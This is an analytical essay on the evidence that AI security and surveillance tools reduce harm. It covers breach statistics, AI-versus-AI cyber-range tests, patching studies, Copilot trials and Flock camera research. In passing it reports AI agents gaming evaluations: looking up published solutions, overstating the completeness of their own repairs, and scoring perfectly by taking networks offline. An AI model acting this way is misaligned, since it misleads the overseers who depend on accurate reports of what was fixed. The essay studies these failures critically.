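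Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a similar pattern in the number of people whose personal details a breach exposes. The chance that a breach exposes at least V identities falls roughly as 1/V^0.7. Because the exponent is below 1, the total exposed grows faster than the number of breaches. If breaches arrive at a constant rate, doubling the period multiplies the typical total by about 2^(1/0.7), or 2.7, even if security has not changed. Because a few very large breaches make up much of the total, a few quiet years after a company adopts an AI tool are weak evidence that breaches have become smaller.

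For companies listed on a stock exchange, an event study can also estimate the cost of a breach. The analyst uses the share's usual relationship with the market to predict how its price would have moved on the day the breach was announced, then subtracts this from the actual movement. If a share that normally tracks the market falls by 3% on a day when the market falls by 1%, the abnormal return is −2%. For a company worth £10 billion, that is a loss of £200 million in market value. Most published studies of breaches find average falls of a few percent at most, and some find that the fall fades within days.

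The share price includes investors' estimates of costs that a company has not yet paid, such as fines and lost customers. It leaves out harm to the people whose data leaked, and other news on the same day can hide the breach's effect. Event studies also cover only breaches that became public. They can help estimate the cost of a breach that a tool prevented, but they cannot show how many breaches it prevented.

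### Complaints, incident lists and exploited flaws

Complaint databases such as IC3's depend on victims who know they have been cheated and think a complaint is worth the trouble. The count will rise if a bank's fraud alerts include a link to the complaint form, and may fall if a bank refunds customers immediately. Cifas's records depend on what its members find and file. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that members filed more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for a first half. Better detection of false identities would also raise that number.

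In the British government's latest Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 19% of businesses and 14% of charities reported being victims of cybercrime in the past year, about the same as the year before. Organizations can report only the intrusions they notice, so if new detectors help them notice more, the reported rate could stay flat even while actual intrusions fall.

Public incident lists tend to over-represent well-known victims. Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, merged two such lists into 36,030 records, then removed 2,618 near-duplicates, mostly prominent incidents that appeared in both. One of the lists draws on news reports and security blogs and over-represents prominent incidents. A security company that publicises the intrusions its AI catches may therefore increase the apparent number of attacks.

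For software flaws, the main outside record is the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. It lists CVEs only when there is evidence that attackers have used them, so it misses flaws that are exploited unnoticed. AI can distort the record by improving monitoring, which adds entries for exploitation that would have gone unseen. AI that finds flaws can also lower the share of CVEs that are exploited by increasing the total. If attackers exploit 200 of 20,000 CVEs and AI tools find another 20,000 that no attacker uses, the share drops from 1% to 0.5%, but there are as many attacks as before.

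Percentages can also mislead in surveys of victims. The security company Sophos (2026) reports that 18% of ransomware attacks began with an exploited vulnerability, down from 32% the year before. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Companies might be repairing flaws faster, perhaps with AI. But the percentage would also fall if attacks by other routes, such as email, increased. For example, if 32 attacks exploited vulnerabilities each year, they would make up 32% of the total one year and 18% the next if attacks by other routes rose from 68 to 146.

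### Ransom payments in 2025

Researchers can track ransomware through two outside records, payments and leak sites. Gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, whose transactions are public, so analysts can add up payments to accounts they have linked to gangs. Gangs also run leak sites, where they name victims and threaten to publish their data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that payments fell 8% in 2025 to $820 million, by the analysis firm Chainalysis's estimate, while the number of victims named on leak sites rose 50%. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* adds that the share of victims who paid fell from 63.8% to 28.8%, and that the median payment rose 368% to nearly $60,000.

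The reported 8% fall in payments, to $820 million, may not be real. Chainalysis expects the $820 million to approach or exceed $900 million as it identifies more payments. The 8% fall implies a 2024 total of about $890 million, so the revision alone could erase the decline. Payments through channels that analysts cannot trace would be missing from both years. A seller of defensive AI could present the original figures as a success, because attacks surged while criminals appeared to earn less.

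Ransomware leak sites are also an unreliable measure of attacks. They mostly name victims who have not paid, so the number of names depends on how many refuse. If gangs attack 100 companies a year and the number that pay quickly falls from 60 to 40, the number left to name rises from 40 to 60, a 50% increase with no change in attacks. Gangs also invent victims, repost old ones and copy names from each other. When a site goes offline, its victims disappear from the count. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* reports that SafePay's listed victims fell from 97 to 22 between two quarters, and that its site was inactive from mid-March.

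The fall in the share of ransomware victims who pay is larger and harder to dismiss, though analysts disagree about its timing. ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Trends in 2026 Shift Toward Data Extortion Without File Encryption* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes a steady decline from 76% in 2019, whereas Chainalysis still put the share at 78.9% in 2022. ThaiCERT credits better backups, which let companies restore files without paying, and adds that gangs have responded by stealing data and threatening to publish it instead of locking files. Policing is another possible explanation. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) pointed to law enforcement, victims' reluctance to pay and gangs' changes of strategy when the number of listed victims dipped in the second quarter of 2025.

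AI could have contributed in two ways. If AI tools kept gangs out, the number of victims should have fallen, unless gangs tried much more often. But Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 6,256 listed victims in the first half of 2026, up 32%. If AI tools let companies catch intruders before they did much damage, more victims could refuse to pay. That fits the falling payment rate, but backups could also explain it. Separating the effects of AI detection and backups would require records of which victims had each and which paid. Insurers are well placed to collect those records.

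### What a national total can rule out

People also treat rising totals as evidence about AI. In *The AI paradox*, Aubrey opens with the £629.3 million that criminals stole in Britain in the first half of 2025 and argues that adding AI models does not automatically reduce fraud losses. He works for Quantexa, which sells a rival approach. His conclusion may be right, but the total cannot support it, because losses might have been even higher without the models.

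Losses from remote banking fraud, in which criminals get into a victim's account online or by phone, fell by 27% in 2025 while cases rose by 11%, according to UK Finance (2026). The average loss per case therefore fell by about a third. This would be expected if banks were spotting intruders sooner, but a few very large cases in 2024 could produce the same pattern. Card fraud on remote purchases shows a weaker version of the pattern, with cases up 13% and losses up 3%.

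National totals can also test very large claims. Suppose a seller says that its new tool, installed this year at banks with half the market, stops 90% of fraud there. National losses should then be 45% lower than they would be without the tool. British payment fraud losses rose by 8% in the first half of 2026, so they would have had to rise by 96% without it. The seller would need separate evidence that fraudsters had nearly doubled their efforts.

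This test cannot detect small effects. A tool that cuts losses by 10% at banks with 5% of the market lowers the national total by 0.5%, and UK Finance's revisions can be larger than that. It first put losses for the first half of 2025 at £629.3 million. It later reported that losses rose 8% to £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, which implies a revised 2025 figure of about £611 million, a change of 3%.

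## Laboratory tests of AI defenders

National totals combine a tool's effect with everything else that affected them that year. In a laboratory, researchers can run the same attack with and without the tool, so they can judge much better what caused any difference. But the attack is artificial. Medicine separates efficacy, whether a treatment works under test conditions, from effectiveness, whether it works in ordinary use. A pill may cure nearly everyone in a supervised trial but far fewer people at home, where they forget to take it. A defensive tool has efficacy if it stops attackers on a test network, and effectiveness if the organisations that use it suffer less harm.

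In *Selected Copilot Experiments*, a set of slides from Microsoft's economics office, Edelman (2024) calls field experiments the gold standard but gives privacy and the difficulty of measuring "better" work as reasons for testing in the laboratory.

### AI defenders against AI attackers

A cyber range is a replica of an organisation's network, built for practising attack and defence. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker on two of them, first alone and then against an AI defender. One range modelled a technology company and the other a healthcare provider linked to a government agency. The attacker always ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, while the defender ran on either the same model or a smaller one, alias2-mini. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents.

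| Network | Defender | Attacker's time | Machines compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, better run | 4h 11m | 11 of 13 |
| Company | None, other run | 5h 04m | 6 of 13 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12h 09m | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4h 45m | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | about 48h over five sessions | 16, some outside the planned 15 |
| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6h 53m | 0 of 15 |
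| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4h 39m | 0 of 15 |

The Opus defender stopped the attacker completely on the second network. On the first, it slowed the attacker from about 4 hours to 12 and cut the number of compromised machines from 11 to 6, but the attacker still took control of the company's accounts. The defender had changed passwords across the network but left the default ones on the monitoring software, whose logs contained the new passwords.

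With so few runs, some of this may be chance. In the other undefended run on the company network, some workstations crashed and the attacker took six machines, the same number it later took against the defender. On the second network, the researchers stopped the defended run after seven hours, although the attacker had needed about 48 hours when there was no defender. The smaller model got a perfect score there mostly because strong passwords and limits on login attempts were already in place and kept the attacker out. The model put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network.

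The researchers also gave the defender a 30-minute head start and administrator access to every machine. Their attacker was noisier than they had instructed it to be, which made it easier to detect.

In smaller tests lasting an hour, a defender that guarded one of two web servers only reduced the number of targets the attacker captured from six to four, because the attacker used the other server. When agents guarded every machine, the attacker captured nothing. On a 30-machine network, though, the agents achieved this by blocking so much traffic that no server remained reachable. The researchers scored only what the attacker captured, so a defender could get a perfect score by taking the company offline.

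The contests in *Cybersecurity AI*, from the same company, did score whether services stayed up. In 23 matches of 15 minutes, two teams of agents running Claude Sonnet 4 each defended a machine while attacking the other team's identical one, for a total of 46 attempts each at defence and attack.

| Criterion | Successes out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 (54%) |
| Defender also kept services fully available | 11 (24%) |
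| Defender also suffered no break-in | 7 (15%) |
| Attacker broke in | 13 (28%) |

Defence succeeded about twice as often as attack by the loosest criterion and about half as often by the strictest. The defence success rates in the second and third rows do not differ significantly from the attackers' 28%, but with only 46 attempts, the two sides may still have differed. For the second row, the margin of error runs from defenders 14 points ahead to attackers 22 points ahead.

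In the published match results, attackers broke into 8 of the 25 machines with a fix (32%) and 5 of the 21 without one (24%), so fixing a flaw did not visibly reduce break-ins. Attackers and defenders probably both had more to find on machines with easy flaws, and some break-ins may have come before the fix. Still, the number of patches in this contest was a poor guide to the number of break-ins.

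AI agents can also score well on tests like these by recalling or looking up known solutions. In one of the Alias Robotics tests, an attacking agent appeared to capture 19 of 27 targets, but it had looked up published solutions for five of them. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tried to avoid this by using five software environments whose flaws had no public fix, including some that the researchers had reported privately. They asked seven AI systems to exploit each flaw and, separately, to repair it without breaking the program, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

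Repair scored higher than attack in two environments (0.50 against 0.33, and 0.38 against 0.32). Attack scored higher in the other three, by as much as 0.60 to 0.08. The two scores measure different things, so the size of the gap means little. It can also mislead a company choosing a repair tool. On 209 flaws that were already public, GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 175 and exploited 161, while GPT-5.5 repaired 178 and exploited 201. GPT-5.3-Codex appears to favour defenders only because it is worse at attacking, and GPT-5.5 is slightly better at repair.

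Heldt and colleagues then checked whether repairs lasted. In 92 of 524 tests where a defender had stopped the original attack, at least one other attack worked. In a separate experiment, the attacker could read each repair before trying again, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. That total includes rounds in which the repair broke the program, and the rounds were not independent because each built on the one before. Agents also overrated their own work, as nine of 12 repairs to undisclosed flaws that they declared complete earned less than full marks. A company that relied on its AI's reports would therefore overcount the flaws fixed.

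### AI-written patches

The largest of these tests of AI repair comes from 1Password, which sells password managers and other security software. The paper was the first project of its new research team, so the company stood to gain publicity from a striking result. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in software such as Linux and Chrome. The real fix for each flaw needed changes in several parts of the code. The models made 6,480 attempts at fixing the flaws, and the researchers excluded 400 in which a model had sought out the real fix.

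The success rate depends on what counts as a fix. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 46% of the LLM-written patches closed the hole without opening a new one, but only 26% did so without changing how the rest of the program behaved. The figure falls to about 17% after excluding fragile patches, which blocked the known route to the flaw but left the flaw itself in place. Clean fixes rose to 31% when the models received correct guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong.

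A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, points out that the two models under test also graded the patches, and that their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. In one case, 248 Linux patches contained a known bug and the graders caught it in only 24. Such errors make the patches look better than they were, so they support the paper's warning about AI patches but undermine its exact percentages.

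The post's better objection is that the study did not compare the AI with human engineers given the same amount of time, so how much the AI helps is unknown. The Linux maintainers' own first fix contained the same bug that the graders missed.

The results may also become outdated quickly. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that detection and repair rates rose from roughly 50% in October 2024 to 75–80% in September 2025, though it used different problems from 1Password's deliberately hard ones. After publication, 1Password acknowledged feedback that its cost limits and default settings may have lowered the models' performance. But newer models also struggle with hard cases. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.22 out of 1 for repair in tests by Heldt and colleagues on undisclosed flaws.

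Each attempt in the 1Password study cost between $2 and $3 in computing, and one patch in four was clean, so a clean fix cost about $10. Most of the expense is likely to be the time an engineer spends finding the clean patch. Project Glasswing, covered in a later section, provides evidence on how many real flaws get fixed when that checking is part of the job.

### Trials with human analysts

Security analysts read alerts, decide which ones matter and respond. Microsoft sells them an AI assistant called Security Copilot. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on two simulated attacks in which a random half of the participants had the assistant. Among 147 professionals, those with Copilot were 22% faster and 7% more accurate overall, but they were 26% slower at choosing a response to the attack, which the researchers attribute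 mainly to Copilot's loading time. Among 149 novices, Copilot users were 26% faster and 35% more accurate.

The professionals in both groups worked without their usual tools, so the trial probably overstates what Copilot would add in a real workplace. With Copilot, the professionals' written summaries of the attack contained 49% more key facts, but an AI graded them, and the researchers did not ask it to look for false statements, which are a real risk. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries that AI wrote on its own often contained errors or left out critical details.

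Participants misjudged how much Copilot helped them. Novices estimated that it saved them 38 minutes, but the control group finished only five minutes later, partly because many of its members gave up. Surveys that ask buyers whether AI has helped them may contain similar errors.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of the field, classifies the novice trial as a vendor's evaluation of its own product that nobody has independently replicated. A later Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), reported similar gains for staff who manage company computers, who were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time.

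The newest trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), also from Microsoft, tests an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing. It assigned 167 analysts to work with the agent's verdicts, without them, or with the emails arranged in the agent's order without telling them. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

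About 83% of that gain comes from having nobody read the emails the agent judges harmless. Bono calculated this effect afterwards, since the analysts in the trial read everything. The 6.5 figure also depends on the agent making no mistakes, and it made none on a sample with only 11 malicious emails. At the 80% accuracy that Microsoft finds in larger samples, the gain is 5 times. If 20% of reported emails are malicious instead of 12%, it drops to 3.1 times, because there are fewer harmless emails to skip.

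Bono also planted errors in the agent's verdicts. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. He concludes that there is little point in showing analysts emails the agent has called harmless. But the analysts who saw its verdicts still caught more than half of its misses, all of which would get through if nobody read those emails.

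Whether the agent reduces harm therefore depends on staffing. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious. At 80% accuracy, the agent flags 96 of the 120 and closes the other 24 without an analyst reading them. Analysts confirm 88% of the malicious emails it flags, so they catch about 84. Without the agent, analysts catch 79% of the malicious emails they read, which is about 95 if they have time for all 1,000 emails but only 28 if they have time for 300. With the agent, the fully staffed team catches 11 fewer malicious emails and the overstretched team catches 56 more.

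For the fully staffed team, Bono estimates that the agent lowers the share of malicious emails caught by 4 percentage points after adjusting for the analysts' experience, a difference that could be due to chance. He concludes that protection does not suffer, but the data are also compatible with a loss of about 15 points.

No standard test measures how much AI speeds up security work. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the time saved at 22% to 30%, based on these trials and a study of live operations. It notes that the evidence does not isolate the time analysts spend correcting the AI.

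### Would ordinary controls do the same job?

Sellers of defensive AI often argue that only AI can stop AI attackers, because they move too fast for humans. MalwareTech, the security researcher who halted the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, disputes this in *Machine Speed is a lie*. He argues that fast automated attacks are decades old, and cites the SQL Slammer worm, which doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds in 2003. He also argues that ordinary controls can stop an intruder at any speed. Companies can store passwords where intruders can't read them, give every machine a different administrator password, limit which machines can connect to each other, and have existing software cut off suspicious machines automatically.

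He adds that reading alerts is rarely the slowest step. He cites an estimate that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine. If a company needs 30 minutes after an alert to shut out an intruder moving at that speed, the intruder will spread even if an AI reads the alert instantly.

The cyber-range results support much of this. Nearly every success by the attacker depended on factory-set, reused or exposed passwords, and strong passwords protected the second network even when the AI defender was looking in the wrong place. However, the study only compared an AI defender with no defender. To measure uplift, it also needed a run in which someone spent the 30-minute head start changing the factory-set passwords.

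MalwareTech's case has weaknesses too. Part of it rests on a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, took over an undefended network in only 3 of 10 attempts, and models have improved since. Many companies also neglect ordinary controls. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Without an AI defender, such companies may have very little defence. An AI agent might even apply the basic controls cheaply, since in the small range tests a single Opus agent secured every machine for less than $3. But a company that neglects basics such as changing factory-set passwords may not manage an AI agent well either.

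### From a laboratory gain to less harm

A laboratory test measures how much a tool lowers an attack's chance of success. To estimate how much the tool reduces harm, an evaluator also needs to know how often attacks happen, whether staff act on the tool's output, and where the attackers go next.

Suppose a tool cuts the chance that an attack on a hospital succeeds from 50% to 20%, and a successful attack costs £2 million. If the hospital faces one serious attack every ten years, the tool saves an average of £60,000 a year (0.1 × 0.3 × £2 million). If staff shortages at night and at weekends reduce the benefit to two thirds of the laboratory result, it saves £40,000 a year. If half of the attackers it stops succeed elsewhere and cause the same losses, total harm falls by £20,000 a year. A laboratory test supplies only the 30-point drop. The attack rate, the cost of an attack, the effect of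 staff shortages and the share of attackers who succeed elsewhere have to come from other sources.

Whether a delay helps also depends on staffing. The eight-hour delay on the company network would help a firm with someone on duty to disconnect the affected machines, but not one whose only security employee is asleep.

The attackers in these tests could not switch to an easier target. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* says that real attackers weigh the expected return against the cost, so tripling the time an attack takes may be enough to make them go elsewhere. The tool would then protect its owner better than the laboratory result suggests. Researchers could test this by giving an AI attacker several networks, only some of them defended, and letting it choose which to attack.

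## Comparing organisations that adopt with those that do not

Comparing organisations that use a tool with organisations that don't includes conditions that laboratory tests leave out, such as tired staff, other defences and attackers who can go elsewhere. It is also cheap, because the organisations have already made their choices. But they did not choose at random, and their reasons for buying the tool can produce a difference in outcomes that the tool did not cause.

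Suppose that 400 of 1,000 firms are careful and have a 4% chance of a breach each year, while the other 600 have a 10% chance. A vendor sells a security tool that does nothing. Careful firms spend more on security, so 300 of them buy it, along with 100 of the others.

| | Careful firms | Other firms | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 300 | 100 | 12 + 10 = 22 | 5.5% |
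| Non-buyers | 100 | 500 | 4 + 50 = 54 | 9% |

The vendor can truthfully say that buyers have 39% fewer breaches than non-buyers. A larger sample would not show whether the product caused the difference, since a comparison of a million firms would still give 39%, only more precisely.

An analyst who knew which firms were careful could compare careful buyers with careful non-buyers and would find a 4% breach rate in both groups. Analysts usually know a firm's size, industry and country instead, which may be only weakly related to how careful it is. Even adjusting for a good indicator of carefulness removes only part of the bias. Suppose half of the careful buyers and half of the careful non-buyers hold a security certificate, and no other firm does. If the analyst compares certified buyers with certified non-buyers, and uncertified buyers with uncertified non-buyers, the useless tool still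 seems to prevent 26% of breaches.

The bias can also make a tool look worse than it is. Suppose the same 1,000 firms buy the tool only after a breach. In a typical year, 16 careful firms and 60 others are breached and buy it. The next year, 8.7% of these buyers can expect a breach, compared with 7.5% of the other firms, so the useless tool seems to raise the risk by 16%. A tool that prevented 14% of breaches would seem to have no effect. Yet the useless tool's vendor could ignore the non-buyers and report that breaches among its customers fell 91%, from 76 to about seven.

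Difference-in-differences solves the first of these problems, that careful firms were already safer before they bought the tool. It subtracts the change among non-buyers from the change among buyers, which gives zero if the tool has no effect. The method fails when something else changes at the buyers around the time they buy.

### Security Copilot in live use

Microsoft's security software records how long analysts take over each incident (a group of related alerts investigated together), both at organisations that have bought its AI assistant, Security Copilot, and at those that have not. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) used 180 days of these records, from March to August 2024.

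To build a comparison group, they first estimated how likely each organisation was to adopt Copilot, using factors including its industry, country and number of licences for Microsoft's security products. They then paired each adopter with the non-adopter whose estimated likelihood was closest, a method called propensity score matching. The matched sample had 89 adopters, 88 non-adopters and 95,522 incidents.

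Then they applied difference-in-differences to the logarithm of the time taken to resolve an incident:

log(time) = α + η × adopter + γₘ + βₘ × adopter + controls

Here m is the number of months since adoption, and βₘ is how much more the adopters' times changed than the other group's, on a log scale. The proportional reduction is 1 − e^βₘ. With logarithms, the assumption is that both groups' times would have changed by the same percentage without adoption, rather than by the same number of minutes.

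| Time since adoption | Adopters' time relative to the comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 3% longer | 0.82 |
| Second month | 13% shorter | 0.40 |
| Third month onwards | 30% shorter | 0.049 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if Copilot had no effect. Adopters had been taking 58 minutes on average, so a 30% reduction is about 17 minutes. The 95% confidence interval implied by the standard error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

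The third month's result only just passes the usual 5% significance threshold, and it was one of three months tested. If Copilot had no effect and the three tests were independent, at least one would pass 14% of the time. When the researchers varied their method, the estimates stayed between 23% and 34%, but most narrowly missed the threshold. They suggest that the gain came late because organisations need time to learn the tool.

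Bono and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confounding, in which another cause arrives together with the tool. An organisation may buy Copilot because its security team has just got a bigger budget, which also pays for more analysts, other software and training. Matching on industry and licences does not account for a new budget, so a difference-in-differences estimate would count its effects as Copilot's. Bono and colleagues also point out that every organisation faces the same price, so those that expect to gain most are the most likely to buy. Even if Copilot caused the whole 30% reduction, an organisation that had turned it down should expect a smaller one from adopting it.

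The study kept only adopters that had used Copilot at least 200 times, which adds a little selection bias by leaving out organisations that tried it and gave up. Lowering the threshold to 100 uses barely changed the result.

The researchers are somewhat reassured by similar gains in randomised trials, including Microsoft's own laboratory trials, in which analysts with Copilot were 22% to 26% faster. The two kinds of study have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence that the gain is real. But the researchers' estimate is compatible with any gain from zero to a half, so it would have matched almost any trial result. The study also measures how quickly analysts mark an incident as resolved, so wrongly dismissing a real intrusion would count as a fast resolution.

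### What breached companies pay

IBM's yearly survey makes a simpler comparison, with no matching and no earlier period. *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million. The $1.93 million saving it reports is the difference in average breach cost between companies that use security AI extensively and companies that use none. In an article for executives, IBM describes AI and automation as "delivering" that saving.

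Among the 1,000 invented firms, a tool that does nothing could appear to produce the same saving. Suppose a breach costs a careful firm $1.8 million, because it has backups and a rehearsed plan, and costs any other firm $5.9 million. The 22 breaches among buyers then cost $3.66 million on average, and the 54 among non-buyers cost $5.60 million. The gap is $1.93 million, and the overall average is about $5 million, close to IBM's.

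Selection could explain all of IBM's gap only if a breach at a careful firm cost less than a third as much as elsewhere, which is a very large difference. If it cost half as much, selection would explain a good part of the gap, and AI or something else would account for the rest. The survey doesn't show how large the difference is. Company size could also have the opposite effect. If large companies are more likely to run AI everywhere and also have more expensive breaches, the raw gap would understate what AI saves.

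Comparing companies that use defensive AI extensively with those that use none worsens selection bias, because these two groups also tend to differ most in other ways. According to IBM, one in four organisations have not adopted AI tools in their security operations. In 2026, a company with no AI in its security work probably also has old systems and a small security budget.

The gap between companies that use AI and those that don't has changed little since the 2024 edition of IBM's report, even though the average cost of a breach fell in 2025 and then rose by 12% in 2026. IBM attributed the fall to AI and the rise to the costs of detection, escalation and lost business. The stable gap is consistent with a real saving from AI, but also with a lasting difference between the kinds of company that buy it and the kinds that don't.

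A survey could make a better comparison by asking each company what it spent on security before it adopted AI, and by including companies that had no breach, as insurers' records do.

### Flock's ten per cent

American police forces provide a larger set of adopters and non-adopters. Flock Safety sells roadside cameras whose software reads the number plate of every passing car. The system alerts officers when it detects a car on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles, and lets them look up where a car has been. According to City Journal, the cameras are now in use in more than 6,000 American communities.

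Flock Safety claimed in February 2024, in *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology*, that police solve more than 700,000 crimes a year with its products. The company's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* explains the method. Flock Safety surveyed its customers between April and June 2023 and kept the 123 agencies whose answers were detailed enough. It used regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with others, to relate the crimes these agencies solved with cameras to factors such as cameras per officer. It then applied the result to all its customers.

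The 123 agencies may be unusual, because a police department that counts the crimes it solves with cameras probably uses them a lot. A crime "solved using" a camera might also have been solved without it. If a witness names the thief and an officer then finds his car on a camera, Flock's method can count the case, much as Medicare's contractors credited software with investigations they had already begun.

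The claim also fits poorly with a customer survey published in 2026, in which Flock Safety reports that its technology was involved in about one in five cases that police cleared in communities with its cameras. A fifth of cleared cases would equal a tenth of all reported crime only if police cleared half of all reported crimes and every community in the country had the cameras. Flock itself writes, in its account of the survey, that most reported crimes go unsolved. The newer figure is no more reliable, because it rests on estimates by 307 agencies, but the two can hardly both be right.

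Flock presented the 2024 study as having academic backing. According to IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, the two listed authors were Flock employees. They acknowledged consulting two criminologists, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University and Richard Helfers of the University of Texas at Tyler. In the press release, as reproduced by SecurityInformed, Nhan said he was impressed by the company's academic approach.

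A month later Nhan told a reporter that he "would have done things much differently" (Koebler, 2024, *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*). He said that police departments' records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis, and that he was turning to interviews instead. Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime…* (2024), a hostile summary of the same reporting, adds that the company had brought the two academics in late and was recommending police departments for their next paper. In an email to one department, Nhan said he would like data with a "big swing" between the periods before and after the cameras.

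Choosing cases because they show large changes guarantees an impressive result. A town with ten car thefts one year will sometimes have five the next by chance, and if researchers choose towns because of such drops, any product used there will appear to halve car theft. Nhan's doubts mean that the records behind the figure could not support such precision, but they do not show that the true share is below 10%.

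### Agencies that started at different times

In August 2026 two criminologists and former police officers, Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, released a working paper with a much better design. Flock supplied the dates on which police agencies had started using its cameras, but did not pay for the research or shape the results, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). The outcomes came from crime reports that agencies send to the FBI, rather than from customers' assessments of the cameras.

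The design relies on staggered adoption. Of the 216 agencies that started using the cameras, some did so in 2017 and others as late as 2023. This helps to separate the cameras' effect from a national event in any one year, because the event would fall at a different point in each agency's history. But staggered dates also set a trap for simple analyses. Take three invented towns where thefts would have stayed at 100 without cameras, and where the effect of cameras grows over time:

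| Car thefts | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, cameras from 2021 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Town B, cameras from 2022 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Town C, no cameras | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Between 2021 and 2022, thefts in B fell by 10 while those in C did not change, so the cameras prevented 10 thefts in B. But thefts in A also fell by 10 that year, because its cameras were still becoming more effective. An analyst who used A as the comparison would conclude that B's cameras did nothing. The usual regression for this kind of data averages both sorts of comparison, and the bad ones can dominate, as they did in an analysis of state laws on handheld devices by grantbw4, in *Do handheld device bans actually save lives?*

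The remedy is to use only places without the measure as the comparison. For the group that starts in period g, the effect in a later period t is

ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | starters in g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | comparison group]

where Y is the outcome, E means the average, and g−1 is the last period before the start. For town B in 2022 this gives (90 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −10. The analyst then averages the results over all the starting dates.

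Mourtgos and Adams compared each adopter with agencies of similar population that had never bought the cameras or had not bought them yet. This comparison group had about 1,800 agencies, according to their article in City Journal. The full data include 3,108 agencies without Flock cameras, according to West's *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (2026), a critical commentary from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that campaigns for limits on plate readers. Of the 216 adopters, 168 had data from both before and after they adopted the cameras.

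| In the year after the cameras started | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | −11% |
| Ratio of vehicle thefts to other property crimes | −5.2% |
| Arrests per vehicle theft | +15.9% |
| Median time to recover a car, among cars recovered | −0.28 days |
| Recovery measured across all stolen cars | no improvement |

### How much of the fall the cameras caused

The design gives the right answer only if thefts at adopters and non-adopters would have followed parallel trends without the cameras, so the months before the cameras started matter most. West points out that thefts at the adopters were already falling, relative to the comparison agencies, in each of the four months before the start. Arrests per theft began rising three months before the start. The cameras could not have caused either change because they were not yet on.

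Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge the problem with arrests and offer several explanations. Agencies may have done preparatory work or piloted a few cameras, or the recorded dates may be wrong. In those cases the cameras did have the effect, but it appears too early in the data. Or an agency may have bought the cameras as part of a wider campaign against car theft, in which case the campaign caused some of the effect. They say their data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

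Car theft surged across the country after 2019, and agencies that adopted cameras had more of it than other agencies, so many of them may have bought the cameras after a bad year, as banks tend to buy fraud tools. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) reports West's point that the pandemic and a social media craze for stealing Kias and Hyundais may have pushed thefts up and down at different times in different places. Comparing adopters with places that had no such surge does not remove the surge's effect.

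The ratio of vehicle theft to other property crime is better evidence, because it followed similar trends in both groups before the cameras started. It fell by 5.2%, about half the headline 11%. If both estimates weight agencies in the same way, they imply that other property crime at the adopters fell by about 6% (0.89 ÷ 0.948 ≈ 0.94). Crime of all kinds may already have been easing in these towns, in which case the 11% overstates the cameras' effect. Or the cameras may also have prevented some burglaries, since burglars often drive stolen cars, in which case the ratio understates it. Mourtgos and Adams stress that other property crime fell less than car theft, as one would expect from a tool aimed at cars.

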